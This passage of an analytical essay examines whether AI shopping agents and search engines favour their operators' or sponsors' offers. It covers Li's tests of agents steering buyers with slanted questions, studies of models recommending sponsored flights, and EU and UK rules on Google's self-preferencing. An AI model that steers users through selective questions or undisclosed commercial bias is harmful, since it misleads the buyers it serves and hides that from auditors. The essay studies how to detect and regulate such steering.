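OpenAI has since dropped Instant Checkout from its list of ranking factors. The list now has availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant makes the product or is its primary seller. The last factor depends on who the supplier is, so it would fail identity-blindness, though a loyal agent could defend it if makers give better service. OpenAI also expects to tailor the order more to each user. It warns that the first price a user sees comes from the first merchant listed and may not be the lowest, so a buyer who cares only about price has to check the others.

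One of OpenAI's assurances has become narrower. In late October 2026, its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* said that product results were not ads, "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". By early December, a separate help article with the same title said only that they "are not ads". Because the articles were separate, OpenAI may not have meant to withdraw anything. But a supplier that wanted to hold the company to its word about partnerships had a clearer sentence to quote in October than in December.

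In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic pledges that its assistant Claude will show no ads or sponsored links, and that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers. Anthropic argues that if a user mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without ads would explore the possible causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. It objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they give the operator a reason to prolong conversations. Vice dates the pledge to 4 February 2026, and the wording it quoted is still on Anthropic's site.

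Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish, on the principle that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate any dealings with a business. Its pledge does not explicitly rule out taking a commission on those purchases, which would give the company a stake in the choice of supplier even without ads. Anthropic promises to be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy, but it does not promise never to change it.

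Perplexity started selling sponsored follow-up questions in 2024, a form of steering that is close to the hardest to detect. It has since withdrawn from advertising, which removes one conflict of interest, although the company could reverse that decision.

### Working out what the buyer wanted

Li's test of selective elicitation (steering by choosing which question to ask) shows why loyalty is hard to check. The slanted question left the simulated shopper worse off than a neutral question did in 12 of the 40 cases, and better off in none.

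One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. The first pair is uncomfortable but excels at something the agent never asks about. The second pair is very comfortable, does poorly on that other quality and costs slightly more. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers both truthfully answer "comfort", and both get the second pair. The first shopper cares most about the quality that the agent left out:

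| | Weight on the omitted quality | Weight on comfort | Value of first pair | Value of second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shopper | 68% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Second shopper | 22% | 68% | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The agent served the second shopper well and the first one badly, but the two conversations are identical, so an auditor who read them could not tell which shopper the agent had let down. Li could tell, having written the shoppers' preferences in advance. This is less of a problem for neutrality, because a name swap works even if the auditor doesn't know what the buyer wants.

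Some disloyalty is still easy to find. An auditor can pose as a buyer with a clear instruction, such as "the cheapest kettle, and I don't mind sending it back", and the agent fails if it picks anything but C. It also fails if it picks an offer that is worse than another in every respect, since no buyer could want that. The operator can also let an auditor switch a sponsorship on and off at random, as Wu and Salvi did, to see whether the sponsorship changes the agent's choice. But that last test is a test of neutrality, and an agent that always bought the first kettle on the list would pass it despite being of little use to anyone.

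Ordinary requests often leave the agent to guess what the buyer wants. Models in Wu and colleagues' study recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. An operator could defend the difference as loyalty to the buyer, on the grounds that richer people mind the price less. That defence is weak when the expensive flight offers nothing extra. In a real market, the expensive flight might leave at a better time, and an outsider would then struggle to tell whether the agent was serving the buyer or exploiting them.

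Examining the agent's questions may work better than examining its choices. Li had a language model judge 20 of the slanted conversations. It rated the final recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20, including five in which the shopper did noticeably worse than they could have. But it also judged that the question had failed to cover the real trade-off between the products in all 20. Asking a neutral question also made the choices easier to verify. In 34 of the 40 cases, the shopper's answer to a neutral question was enough to prove, within Li's simplified model, that the choice was close to the best available, compared with 16 after a slanted question. A kettle agent could ask whether saving £3 is worth a slightly higher chance of a return, and record the reply for an auditor to compare with the purchase. Buyers may not want many such questions, since they use an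 agent partly to avoid thinking about the purchase.

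## The view that no ranking is neutral, so disclosure and competition should do the work

Supporters of this view think every ranking involves choices about what to compare. For example, an agent that asks a buyer whether saving £3 is worth a slightly higher chance of a return has already left out noise, colour and the guarantee. Supporters therefore think a law that demanded neutrality would only replace the operator's choices with a regulator's. They would rather make operators disclose their commercial ties and leave buyers free to switch to another agent.

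The classic statement of this view is *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), by the law professor James Grimmelmann. By then, websites that had fallen in Google's rankings were campaigning for "search neutrality", including Foundem, a British price-comparison site. Google dropped Foundem from the top three results to the 70s in June 2006, while Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it highly, as Phillips-Brown (2023) recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality*. Grimmelmann found eight meanings of neutrality in the campaigners' arguments and rejected them all. The table draws on the summary in The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please*.

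| Meaning | What a search engine would have to do | Why Grimmelmann rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Make no distinctions between sites | People use search engines because they make distinctions |
| Objectivity | Return only correct results | Users want different things, so no single answer is correct |
| Bias | Avoid distorting the web | The web is already commercial and full of spam, and the engine would reproduce that |
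| Traffic | Keep sending visitors to sites that depend on them | No site has a right to its old place |
| Relevance | Satisfy users as well as possible | Engines already compete to do this, and regulators couldn't measure it |
| Self-interest | Stay out of businesses that its rankings affect | The risk is real, but disclosing commercial ties is the usual remedy |
| Transparency | Publish its algorithm | Spammers would exploit it, and regulators who saw it in private would struggle to judge it |
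| Manipulation | Rank by general rules, never site by site | The engine has to act quickly against individual spammers |

The sceptical view rests mainly on an objection to equal treatment. An agent that treated all kettles alike couldn't prefer one that works to one that leaks. Goldman goes further in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, arguing that what critics call bias is the beneficial result of search engines tailoring results to users.

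If no ranking is objectively correct, a supplier's higher rank elsewhere is weak evidence that a ranking is unfair. Foundem's supporters pointed to its high rank on other search engines. Grimmelmann replied, in a passage that Goldman (2011) quotes in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*, that Google could equally well have been right and Yahoo wrong. Similarly, if one agent recommends A and another recommends C, they may just have made different guesses about what the buyer wants, without either being biased.

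Grimmelmann's case against the self-interest principle is weaker. Grimmelmann accepts that a search engine might favour its own businesses, and calls the disclosure of commercial ties "sensible", but adds that this is ordinary law and not a neutrality principle. That objection is mostly about labels, since a rule against such favouritism could work just as well under another name.

Grimmelmann's *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012) gives a more practical reason for doubt. It argues that neutrality can only mean an even-handed process. A strict version would require engineers to change the ranking without knowing which sites would gain or lose. That rule would have protected DecorMyEyes, a glasses seller that provoked furious reviews because the attention raised its Google ranking. Google stopped the tactic with a ranking change aimed at such sites.

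A looser version would ban only changes that favour Google at its competitors' expense, but many of those changes also help users. When Google shows its own map among the search results, it favours its map service but also saves users a click. An AI agent's operator could use the same defence if it introduced a one-tap returns button that at first worked only with its own shop. Buyers would benefit but rival seller B would lose sales, and a regulator would have to decide whether to make buyers wait until B could offer the button too.

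### Forbidding a single reason

Phillips-Brown, a philosopher, agrees that a neutral ranking is impossible but thinks some complaints of bias are justified. In Phillips-Brown's account, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if relevance alone affects its ranking. But relevance has several dimensions, and often there is no correct way to weigh them against each other. For example, kettle C is better on price, while kettle A is better on returns. A buyer who wants "a good kettle" hasn't said how to weigh price against returns, so something else has to decide the order.

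Picking at random doesn't solve the problem. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six names, the Republicans have twice the Democrats' chance of getting the interview. If it first tosses a coin to choose the party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. An agent that picks at random must similarly choose whether to draw from offers or from shops.

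Phillips-Brown answers by asking how an outside value, such as the operator's profit, enters the ranking. It can override relevance by putting a worse result above a better one, or it can complement relevance by settling an order that relevance leaves open. Some value always has to complement relevance, but overriding it is avoidable. If B cut its price to £25 and the agent still picked A because of the operator's margin, the operator couldn't excuse the choice by pointing out that every ranking involves values.

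A ban on overriding would still leave the operator a lot of freedom. The operator could give returns so much weight that A beats C, and a buyer who had expressed no view on returns would have little reason to complain. Phillips-Brown doesn't say which values may fill such gaps, and treats it as an open question whether they may include the company's financial interests. Haupt's non-preferencing is stricter because it forbids using affiliation even to break a tie.

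Some defenders of neutrality have asked for little more than a ban on one bad reason for ranking a site lower. Goldman complains in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* that the law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale concentrate on cases where a search engine deliberately demotes a specific site for illegitimate reasons. Pasquale (2013) gives an example in *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*. One company reliably appears in the top five results, and a worse competitor appears on the fifth or sixth page. Google buys the competitor, which immediately dominates the first page, while the better company falls in the rankings. This is suspicious even without a theory of the ideal ranking. The timing isn't proof, since the new owner might have improved the product, but it gives a regulator a specific question to investigate.

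This reply seems right but incomplete. Grimmelmann's eight objections show that a general duty to be neutral would be unworkable, but not that a ban on ranking for one particular reason would be. The example of Google's maps is a bigger problem for such a ban, because the same change can benefit both the user and the company.

### Whether buyers would switch

Sceptics expect an operator that serves its users badly to lose them to competitors. *Search Neutrality ≠ Net Neutrality* (2009), an early example of this view, argues that people left the map site MapQuest for Google Maps because Google Maps was better. Traffic to map sites did not shift unusually when Google began mixing its own specialised results into its main results in May 2007.

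The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a similar case about AI in its 2026 comments to the Autorité de la concurrence. ChatGPT had about 86% of the world's chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, but about 65% in January 2026. Meta AI had less than 1% that month, even though Meta had built it into WhatsApp. ICLE concludes that leadership changes too quickly for regulators to predict who will have lasting power. It warns that early rules could restrict experiments with product design, and argues that existing competition law can deal with companies that shut out rivals. It also cites Judge Amit Mehta, who refused to ban Google from favouring its Gemini assistant in Chrome, since Google's competitors promote their own AI products in the same way.

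ICLE calls itself a non-profit research centre, but that description doesn't identify its funders. Geoffrey Manne, then its executive director, wrote another chapter in the book that contains Grimmelmann's essay. TechFreedom, a think tank, published the book with support from the internet company VeriSign.

The traffic figures are good evidence that people will change assistants, but weaker evidence that they would leave an agent because it favoured its operator's shop. ICLE's comments are mainly about companies promoting their own assistants, and users can see which assistant they are using. Favouritism between suppliers is much harder to see. Pasquale asks how users could know that a search engine was hiding something from them, when they went to it because they didn't know where to look. Pasquale also points out that the complaints against Google came from businesses that wanted users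 to find them. Switching to Bing doesn't help such a business if its customers stay on Google.

The kettle figures show how little a buyer might notice. Suppose the operator's shop were the worse one, with 7% of purchases returned instead of 5%. Someone who bought 50 things a year through the agent would send back an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. They would probably blame the extra return on bad luck. The independent shop might lose thousands of sales, but its owner can't move those buyers to another agent.

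Competition should work better against favouritism that buyers can see, such as recommending a flight that costs twice as much as another. It can also produce alternatives, and Anthropic's pledge to keep adverts out of Claude suggests that operators compete for users who dislike commercial influence. But airline reservation systems favoured their owners even while competing for travel agencies, whose staff used the screens every day and had far more chance to spot a pattern than someone making a single purchase.

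### What European platforms must disclose

If buyers can't see favouritism, the natural remedy is to make operators reveal it. *"Search Neutrality" and Network Neutrality* (2012) describes Pasquale as increasingly emphasising disclosure over rules about conduct. The two sides therefore partly agree, although Pasquale still wanted competition authorities to act against search bias in a 2013 essay.

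The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, is a law of this kind. A marketplace must list the main parameters that determine ranking in its terms for sellers, and explain why they matter more than others. A search engine must publish a similar description. Both must explain how payment can affect ranking, and describe any different treatment they give their own offers. They don't have to reveal their algorithms, or details that would let sellers manipulate the results to consumers' harm. The regulation doesn't forbid a company to rank its own shop first, though other laws may.

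The regulation is still in force but may be repealed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that includes the repeal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the package can't become law until the member states and Parliament agree on a text.

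The case for repeal is that other rules already cover part of what the P2B Regulation does, according to Letslaw's *Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains one difficulty, which is that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, takes some definitions from the regulation, including that of a search engine. The proposal would keep in force, until the end of 2032 at the latest, some provisions that other laws refer to, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an entry in an AI-written tracker.

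Even if the regulation survives, it may not cover every AI agent. ICLE thinks standalone assistants don't clearly fit any of the Digital Markets Act's categories. Because that law takes its definition of a search engine from the Platform-to-Business Regulation, the same doubt probably applies to the regulation too.

### When nobody wrote the ranking down

A duty to list ranking parameters assumes that somebody chose them. But a language model acquires many of its preferences in training, and its operator may not know how much the phrase "award-winning" in C's listing helps C. The operator could ask the model to explain its choice, but the explanation might be plausible and still leave out what affected the choice.

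The operator can still disclose the parts that people decided, including who owns each shop, which suppliers pay, which filters the agent applies and what instructions the model receives. But it is hard to tell from the instructions alone what effect they will have. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, models reacted so differently to the same hint about commissions that nobody could have predicted their choices from the hint.

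Suppliers would learn more from a measured result. An operator could report, for example, that when its own shop and another offered the same product on the same terms, the agent chose the operator's shop 640 times in 1,000. The operator would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model. Publishing this figure would also avoid Grimmelmann's problem with transparency, because a spammer can't exploit it by pretending that the operator owns their shop. Publishing how much the phrase "award-winning" affects the agent's choices would be less wise, since sellers would start using it. The operator could give such figures to a regulator in confidence, although Grimmelmann doubts that regulators would know what to do with them.

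Disclosure can work even if buyers never read it. The Platform-to-Business Regulation is mainly for suppliers, who have a strong reason to study how a platform ranks them. B's owner could use a published figure to improve the shop's listing, complain to a regulator or show that the operator had broken a promise.

### Telling the buyer who owns the shop

On the sceptics' view, the agent may pick A as long as it tells the buyer that its operator owns the shop. Phillips-Brown's distinction between a system's stated aim and its intended aim helps to explain what this disclosure achieves. If the operator promises the best kettle for the buyer but secretly counts its own margin, the agent is biased by the operator's stated standard. When the operator is open about preferring its own shop, the buyer at least knows what kind of help they are getting, though B loses the sale in both cases.

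The evidence suggests that such statements have little effect on what buyers choose. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a "Sponsored" label cut the share of people choosing a promoted book by less than a tenth, if at all. If an ownership notice had the same proportional effect on 1,000 buyers whom the agent sent to A, about 907 would still buy there. Buyers may react differently to ownership than to sponsorship, and some might even find the operator's name reassuring.

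Those people at least saw the label before they chose. When an agent chooses and pays on its own, the buyer may not learn who owns the shop until the receipt arrives, and would then have to return the kettle if they changed their mind. The operator could make the agent pause for approval before paying, but a buyer who gets the same notice with every purchase will probably stop reading it.

A standing instruction might work better. Before the first purchase, the agent could ask, "If another shop sells the same thing on the same terms, should I avoid the shop we own?" A buyer who said yes would get the kettle from B without reading anything further. For other buyers, the notice would be more useful if it included the alternative as well as the owner: "We own this shop. Another shop sells the same kettle at the same price."

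## Which offers count as alike: the Google Search cases

Every neutrality rule needs a way to decide which offers are alike, since nobody objects when an agent treats different things differently. A and B differ only in the shop, so it is easy to write a notice for them: "Another shop sells the same kettle at the same price." That notice doesn't fit C, which is a different kettle at a lower price. The fullest attempt in law to decide which offers are alike concerns Google Search, and it has taken more than 15 years.

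The dispute is mainly over comparison services. Google runs services for comparing products, flights and hotels, and shows them on its search page. Companies such as the price-comparison site Idealo also run comparison services and depend on the same page for visitors. Regulators had to decide which of these services were similar to Google's, and what treating them equally would involve.

### From the first complaints to 2024

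Foundem and other comparison sites began complaining to the European Commission in 2009, and the Commission opened formal proceedings in November 2010. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated the same practices but closed that part of its inquiry in January 2013 without taking action. It concluded that Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results page as improvements for users, even if they hurt some competitors.

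The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion in June 2017 and fined Google €2.4 billion. In its Shopping decision, it objected to two practices in combination. Google displayed its own product comparisons in a box at or near the top of the page, with pictures and prices. Its ranking algorithms also demoted rival comparison sites, so that even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. Google didn't apply those algorithms to its own box. An AI agent would do much the same if it dropped every seller with fewer than 100 reviews but waived the rule for its operator's shop.

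The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024, the legal news site Mondaq reported. Under the ruling, the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains, self-preferencing is an abuse only if it goes beyond competition on the merits and could exclude competitors. A regulator has to show this from the circumstances of the market. The Commission also had to define that market, and Google disputed its view that stores such as Amazon were in a different market from comparison sites. So deciding what is alike under ordinary competition law can take years of economic argument.

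The 2017 decision required Google to treat rival comparison shopping services equally but let it choose how. Google allowed them to bid for places in its shopping box, but in July 2026 a Stockholm court found that the abuse had never stopped and awarded damages to Klarna Technologies, according to PPC Land.

### A rule without a market analysis

The Digital Markets Act was meant to be quicker. Article 6(5) applies to gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2024), which opened the investigation into Google, states that gatekeepers must not favour their own services and products over similar ones from third parties "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". Crawling is the automated reading of web pages, and indexing is storing them for search. Gatekeepers must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory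 conditions.

The rule has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), adopted on 23 July 2026, the European Commission found that Google had broken the rule and fined the company €460 million. PPC Land's summary of the decision puts the fine at about 0.13% of yearly worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 10%. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could seek further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or roughly €49 million a day on 2025 figures.

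Crofts (2026) reports in *Google failed in pursuit of fine reduction in EU self-preferencing sanction* that Google argued it should pay no fine, or a smaller one, because the case was novel and the law unclear. The Commission rejected this argument but took into account that the decision was among the first under the Act. Google also complained that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm. The Commission rejected this too, because Article 6(5) doesn't require such evidence, and added that lower prominence may in itself be bad for the companies that would otherwise have been more visible.

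Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the self-preferencing decision. The deadline would have fallen around early October, and it is unclear whether Google appealed. An appeal would not suspend its duty to comply. In September, Google appealed against two other orders, which require it to share search data and open up Android (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

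The decision applies a three-part test. Google breaks the rule if:

1. it offers a service that is distinct from its search engine, or additional to it, and shows that service with the search results;
2. other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results; and
3. it treats its own service more favourably.

### When part of a page becomes a separate service

The first part of the test requires distinguishing a search engine from everything else. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. According to PPC Land, the Commission decided that part of a results page can fall outside this definition in two ways.

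The first way depends on what people can do with a box. When someone searches for something to buy or book, the Commission doesn't count a box as search engine output if it lets them filter and compare competing offers on the page as a step towards a transaction. When they search for content, the test is whether the box lets them do something other than search, such as play a game. The second way depends on where the content comes from. If Google fills a box from a pool of sources that it selected in advance, the box isn't search engine output, whatever people can do with it.

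The Commission found nine separate services:

| Google's service | Why it counts as separate | Similar services |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Users can compare offers, and the adverts come from a pool of partners | Comparison-shopping sites |
| Flights, trains, lodging and local places (four services) | Users can filter and compare offers on the page | Specialised search sites for travel and local businesses |
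| Google Maps | The Commission had already designated it as a service in its own right | Other mapping services |
| Translation | Users can translate a phrase without searching the web | Translation sites |
| Sports information | Google licenses most of the data from a specific group of companies | Kicker.de, lequipe.fr and flashscore.es |
| Games | Google writes the games itself, and users play them on the page | Browser games sites |

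Google replied that a search engine may answer in any format. It read "in principle, all websites" as a minimum requirement for search engines, which would leave them free to show other things as well. It also pointed out that crawling can miss recent information, so search engines need data feeds and licences too. The Commission agreed about the format but not about the rest.

Google also argued that a feature is a separate service only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission needed evidence of that use. Recital 51 in the Act's explanatory preamble gives this argument some support, since it describes results "considered or used by certain end users" as a distinct service. The Commission instead judged each service's purpose from its functions. This approach is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can list what a box does, but it could classify a feature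 as a separate service when most people see it as just a more detailed search result.

Most shopping agents would be separate services on this reasoning, because they compare offers for someone who is about to buy and many draw on selected pools. For example, merchants have to apply before selling through OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol. Agents that combine sources are harder to classify. Suppose an agent takes six of its ten candidate kettles from merchants' feeds and finds the other four by crawling. The Commission's reasoning about sports data, most of which Google licensed, suggests that six out of ten might be enough to make the agent a separate service.

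An operator can still use feeds, which often give an agent more accurate prices than crawling does. The classification only bars a gatekeeper from favouring the resulting service over similar ones.

### Similar without being substitutes

On the second part of the test, Google argued that another company's service is similar to its own only if people can use it as an alternative. Economists call this substitutability, and they often test it by asking whether customers would switch if one product became slightly more expensive. The Commission rejected substitutability as the standard, PPC Land reports, because lawmakers had deliberately kept concepts used to define markets out of the Act. It held that services are similar if they perform similar tasks and have similar functions, even if they aren't identical and people wouldn't switch between them.

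Article 6(5) covers products as well as services, so the same question could arise about kettles. The answer depends heavily on the test:

| Test of similarity | Is B similar to A? | Is C similar to A? |
|---|---|---|
| Same product on the same terms | Yes | No |
| Similar tasks and functions (the Commission's test) | Yes | Yes |
| Buyers would use it as an alternative (Google's test) | Almost certainly | Only if enough buyers would switch |
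| Same predicted keep rate (one version of Haupt's test) | Not if the shop causes the two-point gap | No |

A regulator can apply the Commission's test without sales data that only the operator holds, but the result depends on how someone describes the task. A saucepan is similar to A if the task is "boil water", while C might not be similar to A if the task is "boil a litre quietly in under three minutes". The wording matters less for search pages, where everyone roughly agrees on what a hotel comparison site does, than it would for an agent choosing among millions of products.

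How broad the test should be also depends on what similar offers are entitled to. If C is entitled only to be assessed by the same criteria as A, counting it as similar constrains the agent little, because the agent may still prefer A for its higher keep rate. If C is entitled to the same prominence as A, a broad test becomes hard to satisfy, because an answer has no room for every kettle that counts as similar.

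Höppner (2024), in *Self-Preferencing in Online Search under Article 6(5) DMA*, interprets the rule as requiring an equal opportunity for similar services. Höppner has represented complainants against Google, and the book grew out of an opinion written for Idealo, but this interpretation is more modest than a right to equal space. It also fits a remark by the Commission's Teresa Ribera in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), that "the best products should succeed because they're better". (The larger figure in the title includes a separate fine over Google's app store.)

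### More than the order of the list

The third part of the test is whether Google treats its own service more favourably. According to PPC Land, the Commission looked beyond the order of results to how often a service appears, how much information Google shows about it, whether it gets pictures or a featured box, and what users can do with it.

Google's product results, for instance, led to a preview page with prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies. They also had their own tab at the top of the search page, which no individual rival had. Results for local businesses had buttons for getting directions and booking a table, and these opened Google Maps. Rival services for hotels and local places had no comparable link to their own maps.

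Google had made changes in March 2024 to comply with the rule. It offered comparison sites richer entries if they supplied data, and it added a box that linked directly to them. The Commission decided that these changes did not make up for the prominence of Google's own services.

It also objected when Google required rivals, without justification, to become its business partners to get equal prominence. Such a requirement turns a competitor into a supplier to Google's own service. An agent's operator could do something similar by giving full descriptions and one-tap checkout only to shops that join its sales programme. If the operator's own shop, A, gets both automatically, B has to accept the operator's terms to be treated the same way.

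Treating comparison services equally doesn't guarantee that shops are treated equally. Only comparison services can bid for places in Google's product adverts. A kettle shop that wants to appear there must pay one of them and give it a stock list, and the service then decides which offers to bid on. Even if Google treated every comparison service identically, the one the shop chose might never bid on the shop's kettle. When an agent hands a purchase over to another company's agent, as Gemini does with Walmart's, an auditor would likewise need to check both agents.

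The decision lets Google either give similar services the same prominence or remove the extra prominence from its own, without prescribing a layout. Alphabet (2025), Google's parent company, had already complained that after more than 40 submissions on possible solutions and over 300 meetings with industry, it still disagreed with the Commission about how results should look. Google had less reason to settle because it could keep its layout while the argument continued, but the disagreement still suggests that "equal prominence" is far from something an auditor can simply measure.

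An agent's answer raises the same problem. Suppose an agent names B first but gives it ten words and a link, and gives A sixty words, a photograph and a button that completes the purchase. A test of order alone would show that the agent favoured B, while the Commission, using its approach, would probably find that the agent favoured A. An auditor can count the words and buttons, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give first place compared with a photograph.

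### The British rule

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed its own fair-ranking requirement on Google on 17 June 2026. Google has until 17 December to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The legal text, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, requires Google to apply the same objective criteria to its own products and services as to "equivalent" ones from third parties. It doesn't define "equivalent", so it leaves open which offers count as alike, the question that took up much of the European case.

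The British rule is clearer about payment. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has any other commercial arrangement with it. A publisher is anyone who puts content on the web, including a kettle shop with a website. The European case concerned only Google's own services, while the British rule therefore covers affiliation through either ownership or payment. But the rule doesn't apply to results that companies pay for. If Google charged shops a commission on sales made through an agent, it couldn't let the commission affect the agent's ordinary recommendations, but it could sell a separate advertising slot.

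The two regulators also differ on design. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* use Google's flights box as an example. Google may design the box as it likes and include only its own material, but it must use objective criteria to decide where the box goes on the page. In the European decision, the selected pool is one reason to treat a box as a separate service, and the box's pictures and filters count as possible favouritism. A box that is lawful in the UK could therefore be unlawful in the EU.

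The CMA had less evidence of wrongdoing than the Commission did. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) reports no direct evidence that individual ranking decisions were unfair. But the CMA had not audited the algorithms in detail, so its failure to find bias is weak evidence that none exists. Google (2026) maintains that it gives its own products no special treatment. The CMA acted largely because publishers couldn't check Google's promises and some had held back investment as a result.

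The final rule makes checking only somewhat easier. Google must explain how it ranks results and give at least 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to. If at least 50 publishers give feedback on a change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Some respondents had asked for criteria that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the plain meaning of "objective" was clear enough. It will rely on Google's compliance reports and its own power to demand information.

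Google may depart from equal criteria for up to six months while it tests where a new feature belongs on the page, but only as far as is strictly necessary. Six months is a long time for AI products, and a shop that loses its customers during a test may not win them back. This exemption doesn't automatically cover improvements to an existing feature, so Google would need the CMA's approval to use it for a major upgrade to a shopping agent.

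### When there is only one answer

A search page can give two services similar boxes, but an agent that buys one kettle can't give two shops the same prominence. Its choice can still fall under the Digital Markets Act, which defines ranking to include cases where a service presents only one result. Article 6(5) also mentions indexing and crawling, which suggests that an operator can't escape the rule by leaving a supplier out of the candidate set and then ranking the remaining offers fairly.

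Neither remedy the Commission offered Google works well for a single purchase. The agent could give B the same prominence as A over time by alternating between them, but in the kettle example this would mean more returns. It could instead remove A's extra prominence, but when the agent picks only one offer, that might mean never choosing A, even for buyers whom it suits best. Article 6(5) would allow this, because it only forbids treating the operator's own products better than others, but buyers might reasonably object.

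The British wording fits an agent better, because the agent can apply the same criteria to every shop and still choose one winner. If the agent prefers A because buyers keep 95% of A's kettles, it must prefer B whenever B has the higher keep rate and the offers are otherwise equal. To check this, an auditor would need to include purchases where an independent shop has the better offer.

Criteria that apply equally to all suppliers can still favour the operator through proxies such as warehouse delivery. The CMA expects rankings to use criteria such as relevance and quality, which should exclude the most blatant proxies. But many buyers consider fast delivery part of quality, so a regulator would still have to judge how much weight it deserves.

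### Which agents the rules cover

The European decision makes no finding on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results, or on AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission is still discussing the proposals with the company. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days* notes that there is no timeline.

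The decision's reasoning suggests different classifications for different kinds of answer. A summary drawn from crawled pages might still be search engine output, since the Commission accepts that output can take any format. A reply that lets someone filter kettles and move on to a checkout looks much more like Google's product results, which the Commission treated as a separate service. Höppner would count any advice that Google generates on its results page as a separate service. A Frankfurt court interpreted "separate product" more narrowly in a case about an AI Overview, but acknowledged that the status of such summaries was unsettled.

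If AI Mode is a separate service, only companies offering similar services, such as comparison sites or rival shopping agents, would be entitled to equal treatment. That would help Idealo but might not help a kettle shop. The shop would have a stronger case against an agent whose operator also sells kettles. Amazon does, and the Commission has designated its marketplace under the Act. Rufus works inside Amazon's store, so Article 6(5) probably applies when it chooses between Amazon's goods and those of independent sellers.

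The Act's duties apply only to particular services that a gatekeeper runs. Meta is a gatekeeper because of services such as Facebook and WhatsApp, but that alone wouldn't bring Muse under Article 6(5) if Meta launched it in Europe as a separate product. ChatGPT would come under the rule only if the Commission designated OpenAI as a gatekeeper and listed ChatGPT as one of its core services. The usual thresholds include 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the rule wouldn't cover most small agents, however much they favoured their operators' shops.

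It is also somewhat unclear which legal category an assistant belongs to. ICLE argued that standalone assistants don't clearly fit any category, but the Act has one for virtual assistants. The European Commission also counts AI chatbots with search functions among the search engines that may receive Google's search data. It would be awkward for the Commission to treat chatbots as search engines when they receive data but not when they rank results.

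In Britain, the requirement covers ordinary results inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google announced in May 2026 that it would build AI agents into Search, and the CMA says the requirement will apply to further AI features there. The CMA excluded the separate Gemini assistant when it designated Google's search services in October 2025. The rule would therefore cover a buyer's request for a kettle typed into Google Search, but not the same request typed into the Gemini app.

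## Whether neutrality rules make results worse for buyers

The European Commission did not have to show that Google's users were worse off before fining the company for favouring its own services. Operators often argue that such favouritism benefits users, because the operator's own service is convenient and popular. Rivals reply that it mainly diverts sales. Both can be right about the same ranking, so a rival's lost sales are poor evidence that buyers were harmed. If an agent sends every buyer to kettle shop A instead of choosing between shops A and B by coin toss, B loses the same number of sales whether A is the better shop or the worse one, but buyers are worse off only if A is worse.

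### Google's new results page in Europe

Google began rolling out a new results page in Europe on 8 September 2026 to comply with the decision. Foo reports in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that a search for hotels now shows one specialised search engine, such as Booking.com or Expedia, at the top of the page, followed by two others with fewer details. Below them is a row of individual hotels, from which Google has removed features such as real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* that searches for flights, transport and products changed in a similar way.

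Google told Reuters that its changes to search in Europe were the largest reduction in quality in the search engine's 29-year history. It said it had tested the changes on millions of European users, who were very dissatisfied because they had to retype their queries. Retyping is a reasonable sign that people aren't finding what they want, but Google didn't say how often users retyped. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud*, points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google, so outsiders can't verify it.

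Google has dropped a qualifier from one of those figures. It now says that its earlier changes under the Digital Markets Act caused a 30% drop in free traffic to businesses that take bookings directly. Google's legal director first gave the number as "as much as 30%" in Bethell (2024), *An update on our compliance with the DMA*, based on reports by airlines, hotels and small retailers. The figure also measures the effect on sellers and doesn't show whether buyers were worse off, because a traveller who books through a comparison site instead of the hotel's own site might pay more, less or the same.

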